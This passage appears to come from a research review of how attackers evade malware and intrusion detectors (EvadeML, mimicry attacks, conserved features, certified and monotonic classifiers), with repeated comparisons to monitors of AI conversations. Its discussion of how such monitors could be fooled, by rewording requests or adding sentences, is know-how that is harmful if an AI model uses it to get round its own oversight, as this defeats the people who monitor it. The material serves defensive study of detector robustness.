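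In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) answered the objection that evasion depended on a flaw in how PDFrate read files. Their program, EvadeML, uses the detector's scores to guide a search for altered versions of a malicious file. It doesn't need the feature list, the training data or the algorithm, although Xu and colleagues used a rough idea of the type of features to decide which kinds of changes to allow. EvadeML opens each version in an isolated virtual machine to check that it still does what the original did.

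They tested it on a reimplementation of PDFrate with the 135 published features and on a second detector, built by Šrndić and Laskov. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013) describes this second detector, which judges a file by the "side-effects from malicious content" on its structure. The objects in a PDF form a tree, and each of the detector's 6,087 yes/no features recorded whether a particular path through the tree was present. Šrndić and Laskov considered it highly robust. Under the strongest mimicry attack they could think of, the number of malicious files it missed rose only from 28 to 30 out of 5,000. But they had assumed that attackers could only add things to a file, because removing anything might break the exploit.

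EvadeML found versions of all 500 malicious test files that evaded each detector. This took less than six days for PDFrate and about two days for the other detector, on one ordinary desktop computer. Some files needed hundreds of changes, but 155 of the 500 needed only one to evade PDFrate. The 500 files came from a collection of nearly 11,000. Xu and colleagues excluded most of the rest because they showed no malicious network activity in the virtual machine, and this selection probably doesn't make the sample easier to disguise.

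Xu and colleagues blame the features. In one example, the most important feature was the number of fonts. Most malicious files in the training data had none, because an exploit needs no text and malware writers hadn't bothered to include any. PDFrate was therefore relying on a habit that malware writers could drop at any time. The number of JavaScript markers looked more promising, since most PDF malware relies on JavaScript. But EvadeML often reduced this number without stopping the code from running, because the feature counted an optional label for the code, not the code itself. A feature can therefore seem to measure something essential to an attack while actually measuring something optional. A conversation monitor could have the same problem if it detected the feature "asks for attack code" by looking for particular words.

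For 388 of the 500 files, versions made to evade the structural detector also evaded PDFrate, even though EvadeML had not used PDFrate's scores to make them. Only two files had versions made to evade PDFrate that also evaded the structural detector. The structural detector was therefore harder to evade by accident, but EvadeML could still evade it by targeting it directly.

### A correction to the 100% result

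Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found that a bug had made EvadeML compute the wrong features for the structural detector. When they fixed the bug and repeated the attack on 100 files, it failed on 16, so the detector's evasion robustness was 16%, not 0%.

The name Hidost refers to two detectors. Xu and colleagues use it for the original, which has 6,087 features. Tong and colleagues call the original SL2013 and use Hidost for a later version with 961 features. The correction from 0% to 16% applies to SL2013. Tong and colleagues tested the later version separately and found that its robustness was only 2%. Šrndić and Laskov had merged features with similar meanings in the later version, partly to make evasion harder, but it was less robust against EvadeML than the original.

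Even after the correction, EvadeML evaded SL2013 for 84 of 100 files. But the correction makes the more detailed findings about SL2013 less certain, including how often evasions carried over to PDFrate. The main result for PDFrate held up better. Tong and colleagues tested a version with the same 135 features but a different algorithm, and its robustness was 2%.

But when they reduced each of the 135 features to a yes or no, recording only whether its value was zero, EvadeML failed on all 100 files. The detector still distinguished ordinary malicious files from harmless ones with an AUC above 0.99. An improved mimicry attack had somewhat more success against this version. Still, the result counts against the strongest form of the pessimistic view, because it shows that detectors using the same known features can differ greatly in how well they resist a particular attack, depending on how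 they represent those features.

EvadeML also had advantages a real attacker might not have. It received an exact score for every attempt, could make as many attempts as it needed, and ran against a detector that never changed. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the scores might make their method infeasible, but they doubt this would solve the underlying problem, because attackers could practice on a similar detector of their own.

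### Using disagreement to mark doubtful verdicts

Smutz and Stavrou responded to the 2014 attack by changing what PDFrate does with its trees' votes. Most of the altered files had scores in the middle of the range, which is unusual for ordinary files. Nearly all the trees agree on files that resemble the training data. They agree less on unfamiliar files because each tree was trained on different files and features, and so extrapolates differently.

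Smutz and Stavrou measure agreement as

A = 2 × |v − 0.5|,

where v is the share of trees that vote "malicious". If 80% of the trees do, A is 0.6. If the trees split evenly, A is 0. When A is below 0.5, which means that the score is between 25% and 75%, PDFrate gives the verdict "uncertain". They call this method mutual agreement analysis.

Keeping part of the detector secret would have exposed most of the mimicry attacks. As the earlier table shows, an attacker who knew everything got 33 of 100 files to score below 25%, while attackers who knew less got at most 10. Smutz and Stavrou also tested the full-knowledge attacker's files on a second version of PDFrate, which used the same features but was trained on a larger, unpublished set of files, and only 7 of the 100 scored below 25%. Smutz and Stavrou suggest that organizations using a public detector could train it on their own files and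 keep those files secret.

A wider band of doubtful scores stops more attacks but marks more ordinary files as doubtful. The 2015 report measures this trade-off for the second version of PDFrate, against an attacker who knows the features and the algorithm. The ordinary files are 12,000 uploads to VirusTotal, an online virus-scanning service, and half of them are malicious.

| Scores that count as doubtful | Ordinary files marked doubtful | Attack files judged harmless |
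|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84% |
| 40% to 60% | 0.9% | 31% |
| 35% to 65% | 1.9% | 12% |
| 25% to 75% | 3.7% | 7% |
| 15% to 85% | 10.8% | 6% |
| 10% to 90% | 22.6% | 0% |

A fairly narrow band stops most of this attack, but stopping all of it would mean marking more than a fifth of ordinary files as doubtful.

A person or another program then has to check the doubtful files, and where malware is rare, nearly all of them will be harmless. In the 2016 test on web and email traffic, the original version of PDFrate marked 1,630 of the 100,000 files as doubtful, and only 19 of those were malicious. That might be acceptable if a slower automated check can handle 1.6% of the traffic, but it would be a poor use of human reviewers.

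The doubtful files are also useful for retraining. In a separate set of 10,000 files from the same traffic, PDFrate classified 200 as doubtful or malicious. Smutz and Stavrou added only those 200, correctly labeled, to the training data, which reduced false positives about as much as adding all 10,000 would have. A team that reviews doubtful files by hand could improve its detector with far less labeling, though they tested this on ordinary files and not on repeated attacks.

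Their method did less well against reverse mimicry, in which the attacker starts with a harmless file and inserts malicious content while changing as little else as possible. Davide Maiorca and colleagues had developed three forms of this attack, none of which requires knowledge of the detector. Smutz and Stavrou tested 100 files of each form. The original PDFrate classified 200 of the 300 as harmless, even with the new verdict available. The version with more training data classified 81 as harmless. All 81 were of the same form, which hid the malicious content where PDFrate couldn't read it. Once other software had extracted that content, both versions detected it easily, with scores of 98% and 100%. The method depends on disagreement between trees, and the trees use only the features, so it can't help when the features contain no sign of the attack.

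Smutz and Stavrou say that their method can't detect strong mimicry, meaning files whose scores look like those of ordinary harmless ones. They claim only that it forces attackers to imitate harmless files much more closely. Both sets of attacks came from studies published before the new defense. The 2014 attackers were already trying to get the lowest scores they could, so the test was a serious one, but they had no chance to adapt to the doubtful band. Devos, Perini and colleagues (2023) continue the general approach in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, looking for inputs that produce an unusual combination of outputs from the individual trees.

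The VirusTotal files also provide some evidence about attackers outside the laboratory. They date from the year after Smutz and Stavrou last retrained the second version of PDFrate. Its accuracy did not fall steeply during that year, although its features had been public since 2012 and the code for the 2014 attack was freely available. Smutz and Stavrou suspect that malware authors weren't trying to evade PDFrate. Publishing the features made evasion possible, but few attackers seem to have had a reason to try. They would probably have a stronger reason to evade a detector that blocked them from something they wanted, as a monitor on a widely used AI model does.

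The disagreement method also depends on having plenty of features. To find out why it works, Smutz and Stavrou built detectors from 100 support vector machines, a type of classifier that the optimization attack could almost always evade. When each machine was trained on a different sample of the training files, the attack still succeeded on all 100 files. When each machine used a random tenth of the features, the detector marked 92 to 99 of the 100 attack files as doubtful or malicious. With an eighth of the features per machine, it marked only 1 to 5. The defense therefore needs many different subsets of features, and it can fail abruptly if the subsets are slightly too large. PDFrate has 202 features to divide up. A conversation monitor with 12 could give each classifier only one or two, and probably couldn't use this defense without losing much of its accuracy.

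## The case against known features: mimicry of normal program behaviour

PDFrate learned from both malicious and harmless files. An older kind of detector learns only from normal activity and flags anything unfamiliar. It seems harder to evade, because an attacker has to do harm using only behavior that the detector classifies as normal. In 2002, two researchers stated exactly when this is possible. Later work debated whether monitoring more of a program's behavior can prevent it, and how many more false alarms that would cause.

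### Learning what a program normally does

A program has to ask the operating system to open a file or send data over a network, and each request is a system call. Unix systems of the 1990s had about 180 kinds of system call. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, proposed recording the calls a program makes in normal use and then watching for unfamiliar patterns. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

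Their detector slides a short window along the calls and records which call follows which, and at what distance. From the run "open, read, close", it would record read one place after open, close two places after open, and close one place after read. Researchers call these lookahead pairs. To check a new run, the detector counts the pairs it hasn't recorded before.

The lists were short. Forrest and colleagues sent 112 varied messages through the mail program sendmail, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, these reduced to about 1,500 pairs. The list for the printing program lpr had 534. Almost no new patterns appeared after sendmail's first 3,000 calls, and the finished list allowed only about one in two million of the possible six-call patterns. In four kinds of successful attack, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the pairs were missing from the program's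 list.

An analyst could read such a list and look up which pair had caused an alarm, although the pair wouldn't explain what the attacker was doing. The detector also ignored many details, such as which file a program had opened. In a later review, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) explain that they wanted the simplest mechanism that would work, so that it could check every running program in real time. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) found that short sequences of calls also separated normal from abnormal runs of several other Unix programs.

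### When normal and harmful behavior overlap

These tests used existing attacks, whose designers had no reason to imitate normal behavior. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked what would happen if they did. Let N be the set of all call sequences that the detector accepts, and A the set of all sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. Evasion is possible exactly when the two sets overlap:

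N ∩ A ≠ ∅.

The condition is nearly a tautology, but it shows why testing a detector on known attacks proves little. Each known attack is one member of A, which is usually huge because many different sequences have the same effect. N is also larger than the set of runs the detector has seen, since a detector that accepted only exact repeats would raise constant false alarms.

A toy example shows both effects. Suppose every run has three actions and the detector was trained on two normal runs, prs and trq. It accepts a run if each pair of neighboring actions appears in the training runs, so the allowed pairs are pr, rs, tr and rq. The attacker needs to do p and later q. The table compares this detector with one that accepts only whole runs from the training data.

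| Run | Seen in training | Achieves the attacker's goal | Accepted by the pair detector | Accepted by the whole-run detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| trq | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| prq | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| trs | No | No | Yes | No |
| pqr | No | Yes | No | No |

Both detectors catch the obvious attack, pqr. But the pair detector accepts prq, which combines halves of two normal runs, so N and A overlap. The whole-run detector removes the overlap, but it also flags the harmless run trs because it is new. If the attacker could do the same harm with t followed by q, neither detector would help, because trq is a normal run.

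Real sets of sequences can be infinite, but a computer can still check whether they overlap if the detector has limited memory. Wagner and Soto describe each set by a machine with finitely many states, like the ones SpecGuard uses to follow a conversation. Running the two machines side by side shows whether any sequence belongs to both sets. The time this takes grows only polynomially with the machines' size, and in practice it was less than a second.

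A defender can run the same check before deploying a detector. But if the defender's description of A leaves out one way of doing the harm, the check may find no overlap when there is one.

### The test on a published detector

Wagner and Soto nearly made this mistake themselves. They tested pH, which descends from the 1996 detector and slows a program down as unfamiliar patterns accumulate. They assumed that the attacker knew how pH worked and which pairs it listed as normal, and had already taken control of the monitored program without making any system calls.

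They trained pH on two days of downloads from a file server and confirmed that it detected an existing attack on that server. Their search then found no version of the attack that pH would accept, because the attack relied on three calls that no accepted sequence could reach. They replaced it with a different attack that did similar harm without those calls, and the search succeeded. The accepted sequence had 135 calls, only eight of which did the harm. It contained no unfamiliar patterns, so a lower alarm threshold would not have caught it. The search took a few hours.

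pH had therefore blocked one attack completely, along with all the variants the researchers had first allowed for, but it had not blocked the attacker's broader aim. A defender who stopped after the first search would have concluded that pH was safe.

The demonstration covered only one attack, one program and one detector, and Wagner and Soto never ran the new attack against a live copy of pH. They checked the sequence with a stricter detector that used the same training data. They say this was enough to show that a risk existed, but not how large it was.

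They also didn't test whether an attacker could work out the list of normal behavior on someone else's machine. They argue that similar machines should have similar lists and that an attacker needs only the entries the lists share. Forrest and colleagues reply in their 2008 review that lists vary a lot. Only 29% of the unique sequences in the lpr list from a laboratory at MIT also appeared in the list from the University of New Mexico. Neither side measured whether the shared entries are enough for an attack. This variation would give little protection to a conversation monitor that applies the same list to every user.

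### Adding arguments and context

If the problem is that N is too large, the natural response is to give the detector more information about each call. Researchers mainly tried adding the call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open, and its context, meaning the place in the program that the call came from.

Mutz, Valeur and colleagues, in *Anomalous System Call Detection*, built a detector that learns what normal arguments look like. One of its models considers only length. If normal arguments have an average length μ and a variance σ², then the detector gives an argument of length l > μ the probability

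p(l) = σ² / (l − μ)².

For example, if arguments average 20 characters with a standard deviation of 10, a 320-character argument would get 100/90,000, or about 0.1%. An attacker can't hide a long argument by padding it, because padding only makes it longer. Other models use features such as character frequency.

This detector should be harder to evade than one that considers only the order of calls. But it depends on the attack showing up in the arguments, and on those arguments differing substantially from normal ones, both of which Mutz and colleagues state as assumptions. If a harmful argument looks just like a normal one, the detector will miss it, so the overlap condition still applies, with a smaller N.

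Still, the smaller N helped the defender. Inoue and Somayaji (2006), in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?*, report that a similar detector could catch the sequence from the pH experiment, because the camouflage calls had odd arguments. An attacker who knew about the new detector would presumably choose those calls more carefully, but would have fewer to choose from.

Detectors that checked the context of each call led to a longer exchange between attackers and defenders. One detector checked which instruction in the program had made the call. Another also checked the call stack, a record of which functions are waiting for others to finish. These checks were supposed to shrink N and also to limit how many calls an attacker could make undetected. Control returned to the program's own code after each call, so researchers generally believed that an attacker could make at most one undetected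 call, and most attacks need several.

Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005) showed in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* that this belief was wrong. They assumed an attacker who knew the detection method, had taken control of the program, and already had a sequence of calls that the detector would accept. Their tool automatically worked out how the attacker could regain control after each call. With it, they evaded both context-checking detectors on three small programs written for the test.

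They then analyzed three widely used server programs, starting from 100 random points in each. The tool found a way to regain control from 83, 93 and 88 of those points, respectively. Most of the failures occurred because the analysis reached the end of a function and couldn't determine where the program would go next, which a real attacker could often find out. This was a feasibility analysis, and the researchers didn't attack the servers.

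Kruegel and colleagues conclude that the added context reduces the attacker's task to an ordinary mimicry attack. Context still has some use, because the attacker must first find a sequence that the detector accepts. In 2004, Gao, Reiter and Song, in *On Gray-Box Program Tracking for Anomaly Detection*, had studied how hard such a sequence is to find. They also showed that attackers could forge the context, so they assumed it was forged and examined which sequences the detector would still accept.

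They point out that, with other settings equal, a detector that sees more about each call, or remembers further back, accepts only a subset of the sequences it would otherwise accept. To measure the effect, they searched for the shortest accepted sequence containing a common series of harmful calls. On one version of the Apache web server, that sequence had 28 calls when the detector checked the call stack and remembered one previous step. No such sequence existed when the detector remembered two or more steps.

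That is the strongest result for the defense in this exchange, but it applies to only one series of calls. The first search in the pH experiment also found nothing, but a search succeeded after the researchers changed the attack. Gao and colleagues also assumed that the detector had seen every normal behavior in training, so they didn't count false alarms.

Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) reported in *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks* that a defender could defeat the automated attack from 2005 by analyzing the program's code in advance.

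Part of the problem was specific to these detectors, because the attacker controlled the monitored program and could rewrite the memory that the detector checked for context. Someone talking to an AI model controls their own messages but has only indirect control over the replies, so the replies give a monitor some evidence that is harder to forge.

### What a richer view costs

Anil Somayaji, who had helped design both the 1996 detector and pH, thought this contest had led the field in the wrong direction. Researchers had mostly replaced lookahead pairs with exact sequences. A detector that uses exact sequences accepts a six-call sequence only if the whole sequence appeared in training, which leaves less room for mimicry. Inoue and Somayaji (2007) measured the drawbacks of this change in *Lookahead Pairs and Full Sequences*.

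They used old recordings of real programs, including `named`, which looks up internet addresses. After training on 21 days of its activity, they counted the false alarms over the next 12 days. The table shows the daily average.

| Window length (calls) | Lookahead pairs | Exact sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.26 | 9.07 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 34 |
| 20 | 3.85 | 307 |
| 32 | 7.11 | 1,534 |

With a window of six, lookahead pairs raised one false alarm about every four days, while exact sequences raised nine a day. The pairs raised fewer because they allowed about 9.4 million different six-call sequences, compared with 958 for the exact method. Most of those 9.4 million had never occurred, but they included some harmless new behavior, which the pair method therefore didn't flag.

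Earlier experiments had found lookahead pairs and exact sequences about equally good at detecting attacks with windows of 6 to 10 calls, so the larger N did little to weaken detection of attackers who don't adapt. Inoue and Somayaji concede that a larger N makes mimicry easier. To compensate, they suggest using longer windows and checking only a secret random selection of the calls in each window. Lookahead pairs can use longer windows without raising an unmanageable number of false alarms. Their advantage over exact sequences varied by program. Exact sequences raised only about twice as many false alarms on sendmail, and the difference was smaller still on lpr.

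The table supports the view that shrinking N raises false alarms, though not always. It holds when a detector demands a closer match to the same training data. Adding a different kind of information can reduce false alarms instead. Inoue and Somayaji note that a detector that also recorded where in the program each call came from had fewer false alarms than one using exact sequences. A well-chosen feature can better separate normal from harmful behavior, while a stricter match on a poor feature mostly flags behavior for being new.

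Another approach derives N from the program's code instead of its past behavior. The detector then accepts everything the program could legitimately do, so it has no false alarms, and with enough context it can still rule out many mimicry attacks. But Inoue and Somayaji (2006) point out that such a detector can't notice an attacker who misuses code the program already contains. Three of the four successful attacks in the 1996 study did this. A detector designed this way to resist mimicry would have missed those three and could have caught only the fourth, which was also the only one an attacker could plausibly have disguised by mimicry.

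They therefore argue that mimicry is only one weakness among several and doesn't deserve priority over false alarms and missed attacks. Attackers can also evade virus scanners and firewalls, but organizations use them because they stop many attacks with little burden on anyone. They attribute the poor adoption of anomaly detectors to the detectors' training needs and expected false alarms, not to mimicry. They recommend running several simple detectors that measure different things.

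Somayaji was defending his own design, but the false-alarm figures come from public data that others could check. The argument about adoption is harder to assess. As with PDFrate, attackers may have had little reason to evade a detector that few organizations used.

Most readable conversation monitors list signs of harm instead of learning what is normal, which makes them more like virus scanners and other detectors that look for the signatures of known attacks. Wagner and Soto excluded signature detectors from their study because evading them was "child's play", but Rozenfeld and colleagues took signature tools as their model. Such detectors can be easy to evade and still be useful, since many attackers don't try to evade detection. A rule about concepts should also cover more variants of an attack than a rule that matches exact text.

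### The cost of finding an overlap

An overlap helps an attacker only if the attacker can find it, and how hard that is depends on the detector. For the detectors that Wagner and Soto considered, a computer can quickly check for an overlap once someone has described N and A. Fogla and Lee (2006), in *Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems*, studied detectors that check whether network traffic has normal statistics, such as how often each byte occurs. They proved that finding the disguise that best matches normal traffic is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

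The proof that the best disguise is hard to find gives the defender only limited protection, because an attacker just needs a disguise that stays under the alarm threshold. Fogla and Lee found near-optimal disguises with standard problem-solving software. The proof also covers only the worst case, so typical cases may be easier.

Human effort may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. *A practical mimicry attack against powerful system-call monitors* (2008) describes finding a sequence that the monitor accepts as difficult, even after several years of research on automating the search, and proposes an alternative. In the pH experiment, two specialists needed the detector's source code, a copy of its training data, a purpose-built search program and a few hours. Many attackers in 2002 would have lacked the skill or patience to do the same.

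But only one attacker has to do this work if others can copy the result. The off-the-shelf attack that Wagner and Soto picked tried by default to escape from a restricted part of the file system. Confining programs in this way was a common protection at the time. The same escape code appeared in many other attack scripts, and they suspected that whoever wrote the script had copied it. They concluded that once a weak protection becomes common enough, attackers routinely build a way around it into all their attacks.

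## The case for features an attacker cannot give up

The attackers in the PDF and system-call experiments succeeded by changing things that their attacks didn't need. PDFrate counted fonts, for example, and an exploit works with or without them. Some researchers have therefore looked for features that an attack does need. An attacker gains little by learning that a detector checks for such a feature, because removing it would make the file harmless.

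For a detector to work using only such features, every version of the attack must have them, or attackers will switch to a version that doesn't. Harmless inputs must also mostly lack them, or the detector will flag those inputs too. Researchers studying PDF malware came fairly close to meeting both conditions, but not close enough for the short list of features to work by itself.

### Finding what an attack depends on

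Tong and colleagues, who corrected the EvadeML results, call a feature conserved if changing it on its own breaks the harmful function. They looked for conserved features in SL2013, the structural detector with 6,087 yes/no features. Their program removed one object at a time from a malicious file and ran what was left in an isolated virtual machine. If the malicious behavior stopped, the program put an object from a harmless file in the same place and ran the file again. A feature counted as conserved only if the behavior stopped both times.

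Malicious files differ, so one file may need a feature that another can do without. Tong and colleagues dropped a feature if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. That left eight conserved features for SL2013, seven for Hidost, and four for the version of PDFrate with 135 yes/no features. Four of SL2013's eight involve JavaScript. The others include whether the file specifies an action to run on opening and whether it has pages. Attackers can't give up having pages, but harmless PDFs have them too, so that feature is useless for telling malicious files from harmless ones.

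Ordinary statistical methods select features that separate malicious files from harmless ones, so they tend to miss conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used such a method to choose features for SL2013, it had to select 510 features to include all eight conserved ones.

The definition covers only changes to one feature at a time in attacks the defender already has. As the pH experiment showed, blocking every variant of one attack doesn't stop a different attack that does similar harm. PDF malware also has alternatives to JavaScript, which 14% of the malicious files in the test data didn't use.

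### Retraining against a simulated attacker

Tong and colleagues used the conserved features mainly to improve adversarial retraining, in which a defender repeatedly attacks the detector and trains it on the successful evasions. Running EvadeML on real files is slow, so researchers usually simulate an attacker who changes only the numbers. The simulated attacker starts with the features x_M of a malicious file and looks for the features x that minimize

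Q(x) = f(x) + λ Σ (xᵢ − x_M,ᵢ)²,

where f(x) is the detector's score and λ is the cost of a change. With yes/no features, each change adds λ to the total. If λ is 0.005, the attacker will make a change that lowers the score by 0.02 but not one that lowers it by 0.003. The attacker doesn't stop on reaching the threshold but keeps going as long as the score falls by more than the changes cost.

This attacker can do things that no real attacker can, such as deleting the JavaScript that carries out the attack. Tong and colleagues therefore added a constraint,

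xᵢ = x_M,ᵢ for every i in S,

where S is the set of conserved features. The simulated attacker can still change anything else. The retraining loop then has four steps:

1. Train the detector on ordinary malicious and harmless files.
2. Run the simulated attacker on each malicious training example.
3. Add the new lists of features to the training data, labeled malicious, and train the detector again.
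4. Go back to step 2, stopping when the attacker finds no new evasions or after a fixed number of rounds.

Tong and colleagues then ran EvadeML against the retrained detectors with 100 malicious files that were not used in training. The table shows evasion robustness as a percentage of these files, so each percentage point is one file.

| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
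| Simulated attacker, no constraint | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacker, conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |
| Simulated attacker, only JavaScript features fixed | 100% | 53% |
| EvadeML's own evasions | 96% | 98% |

Holding the conserved features fixed made the simulated attacker a much better stand-in for the real one. It also reduced the harm that retraining did to ordinary performance. Without the constraint, retraining considerably lowered Hidost's catch rate at false-positive rates below 1%, where a detector for rare events has to operate. This is probably because an unconstrained attacker strips out the exploit along with everything else, so the defender trains the detector to flag files that are effectively harmless.

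The JavaScript row is less reassuring. An expert asked to name the essential features of PDF malware would probably start with JavaScript. That choice worked even better than the full set for SL2013, but worse than no constraint for Hidost. Tong and colleagues say it is still an open question how much small differences in the conserved set matter.

### Eight features on their own

The retrained detectors still used all of their hundreds or thousands of features. Tong and colleagues also trained a version of SL2013 on the eight conserved features alone, and EvadeML failed on all 100 files. For comparison, they used a statistical method to choose the eight most useful features. Only three of those were conserved, and the resulting detector resisted EvadeML poorly.

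This is the closest published test of whether a short list of features can withstand attackers who know it. Both lists had eight features and anyone could read them, so neither shortness nor readability explains why one failed. The comparison is imperfect because the detector with statistically chosen features was a simple weighted sum, which SL2013 normally isn't. But the result fits Xu and colleagues' finding that the features that best separated PDFrate's training files often reflected malware writers' habits.

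Using only conserved features reduced accuracy on ordinary files. At a false-positive rate of 4%, the eight-feature detector missed 11% of malware. A detector that checked only whether a file contained JavaScript had the same false-positive rate and missed 14%, so the other conserved features added little. Tong and colleagues call both detectors impractical. If 100 of a million files were malicious, the eight-feature detector would catch 89 of them and wrongly flag about 40,000 harmless files.

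Using only conserved features also failed against other attacks. In reverse mimicry, which hides malicious content in a harmless file, attackers evaded the conserved-only versions of SL2013 and Hidost in a substantial share of cases. The files still contained JavaScript, but on paths too rare for the detectors to track. Tong and colleagues then designed an attack on PDFrate's four conserved features that exploited a bug in how the detector's software read files. The detector that used only those four features caught none of the malicious files in this attack.

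In both cases, the attackers kept everything their attack needed, and the malicious code still ran. They defeated only the way the detector measured it. A conserved feature is therefore only as reliable as the code that measures it, and a defender who knows exactly what an attack requires can still fail to detect it.

### Why the retrained detectors held

The version of PDFrate retrained with its four conserved features fixed still had an evasion robustness of 98% against the attack on those features, compared with 100% for the version retrained with no features fixed. Tong and colleagues call it surprising that conserved features can help even when attackers get around them.

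The most likely explanation is that the conserved features helped mainly during training. The simulated attacker could change any of the other 131 features, so over many rounds the detector had to learn to recognize malware that had been altered in many different ways, instead of depending on a few features that happened to separate the original files. When the bug hid the four conserved features, the others still provided enough evidence. Tong and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the 100% result for the version with no features fixed.

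Tong and colleagues tested the retrained detectors against MalGAN, which uses neural networks to work out which features to add to a malicious file. The detectors retrained on EvadeML's own evasions fell to 0% robustness in most cases, while those retrained with conserved features fixed stayed at 100%. Šrndić and Laskov's vaccinated copy of PDFrate also resisted only the attack its defender had prepared for. Training against a simulated attacker who can change nearly everything appears to prepare a detector for more attacks than training against any one real attack, even a strong one.

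The detectors that lasted combined 135 to 6,087 features in a way that nobody could follow by hand.

### Proving that a class of attacks will fail

All these figures come from tested attacks. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to prove that whole classes of attack would fail, including attacks nobody had thought of.

They defined the classes by the main branches of a PDF's tree, those directly below the root. Their data had 42 such branches. One class consists of every way to add content within any one branch. The branch that holds the pages has 1,195 features, so it alone allows 2¹¹⁹⁵ combinations, far too many to test.

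Chen and colleagues calculated the worst case instead. Their method represents any feature an attacker could set to either 0 or 1 as the whole range from 0 to 1, then carries these ranges through a neural network to compute the range of possible scores. If even the lowest score is above the threshold, no attack in the class can succeed on that file. The calculated range can be too wide, so the method sometimes fails to certify a file on which every such attack would fail, but it never certifies one on which an attack could succeed. During training, they minimized the network's ordinary and worst-case errors together.

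The table shows the percentage of malicious test files for which the method proved that no attack in the class would work. The monotonic detector is described below.

| Detector | False positives | Deletion, one branch | Addition, one branch | Deletion, two branches | Addition, all branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.07% | 90% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Retrained on example attacks | 0.15% | 99% | 0% | 87% | 0% |
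| Monotonic | 1.78% | 8% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Verified for one branch | 0.56% | 99.7% | 92% | 85% | 0% |
| Verified for one branch and for all additions | 1.89% | 99% | 99% | 59% | 89% |

The fourth row shows the main result. Its first three guarantees average 92.27%, and the detector classified 99.74% of ordinary files correctly. But it wrongly flagged about 15 of the 2,698 harmless test files, while the ordinary network flagged two. Guaranteeing resistance to unlimited additions raised the false-positive rate to nearly 2%.

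The second row shows how much a test can leave unknown. Chen and colleagues attacked that detector by adding content to one branch, using the network's own calculations as a guide. The detector still caught 84.6% of the files, but they could not prove that it would catch any of them under every attack of this kind. A defender who had only run the attack would not know how many of those files a better attack could get past the detector.

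A guarantee covers only the changes in its class. Chen and colleagues also ran an improved version of EvadeML that could make changes outside that class, and it eventually evaded the detector in the fourth row on every file, but it needed more feature changes than it did against the ordinary network. The easiest file to disguise took 159 changes, compared with 49 for the ordinary network, and the hardest took 475, compared with 133. The attack took between three days and two weeks for each detector.

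They then designed attacks for the strongest detectors. The monotonic detector failed on every file within ten feature changes. The detector in the last row still caught 44% after three weeks, but the search had stalled and Chen and colleagues say it needed improvement, so a better search might lower that figure. None of the guarantees cover reverse mimicry, which evaded the detector in the fourth row every time. The detector in the last row caught 51% of the reverse mimicry files.

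Nobody could read this network, which had 3,514 features and two layers of 200 artificial neurons, but a reviewer or regulator can understand the guarantee that "adding pages to this file will never make the detector pass it," and a computer can check it. For a small weighted sum, a person can do the same worst-case calculation by hand, but the result may be unfavorable. The invented monitor from earlier gave a conversation a score of 1. Removing the largest feature would lower that score by 2, so the monitor has no guarantee against an attacker who can remove that feature.

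### Scores that added content cannot lower

That monitor does have a different guarantee. All its weights are positive, so no feature an attacker adds can lower the score. Such a detector is called monotonic, which means that if no feature of x′ is smaller than the same feature of x, then

f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The property would disappear if the designers added a feature with a negative weight, such as −1 for a stated professional purpose. They might want such a feature to reduce false positives, but users could then lower their scores by adding a sentence.

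In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018), Incer, Theodorides and colleagues applied the idea to Windows malware. They assumed that an attacker can easily add activity to a program but will often break it by removing something it uses. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories from an earlier detector. They dropped network addresses, for instance, because attackers can easily change them in either direction.

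Incer and colleagues had to redesign some features. Attackers can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can't forge one, so the feature became the absence of a signature, which attackers can turn on but not off. Attackers could also switch between two ways of loading the same library function, so the two were merged into one feature that stays on either way. This kind of redesign would suit a readable monitor because it requires knowledge of the attacks but no complicated mathematics.

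On malware that appeared after its training data, the detector caught an average of 62% across five dates at a false-positive rate of about 1%, while an ordinary detector with all the features caught 75%. The paper calls the difference the "cost of security".

Most of that loss was avoidable. Incer and colleagues built a combined detector that flagged a program if either the monotonic or the ordinary detector did. It caught 73% of malicious programs at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic detector accounted for 56 of those percentage points, which attackers could not reduce by adding things to their programs, though they could still evade the detections that made up the other 17. A company could combine a small readable monitor with a larger one in the same way, if it set both thresholds strictly enough to keep the total number of false flags down.

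Monotonic detectors still need updating. The one trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of new malware at first. By June 2014 it caught 44%, and its false-positive rate had risen from 1% to 4.6%. The ordinary detector's catch rate also fell, from 68% to 47%.

The guarantee depends on the assumption that attackers won't remove the incriminating features. Incer and colleagues judged this assumption by reasoning about each category of feature, without running any attacks. Microsoft likewise notes that attackers routinely add harmless features to malware, and that to evade a monotonic model they would have to remove malicious ones instead. Chen and colleagues showed that attackers can sometimes do this. Their monotonic PDF detector resisted additions almost perfectly but failed quickly against an attack designed for it.

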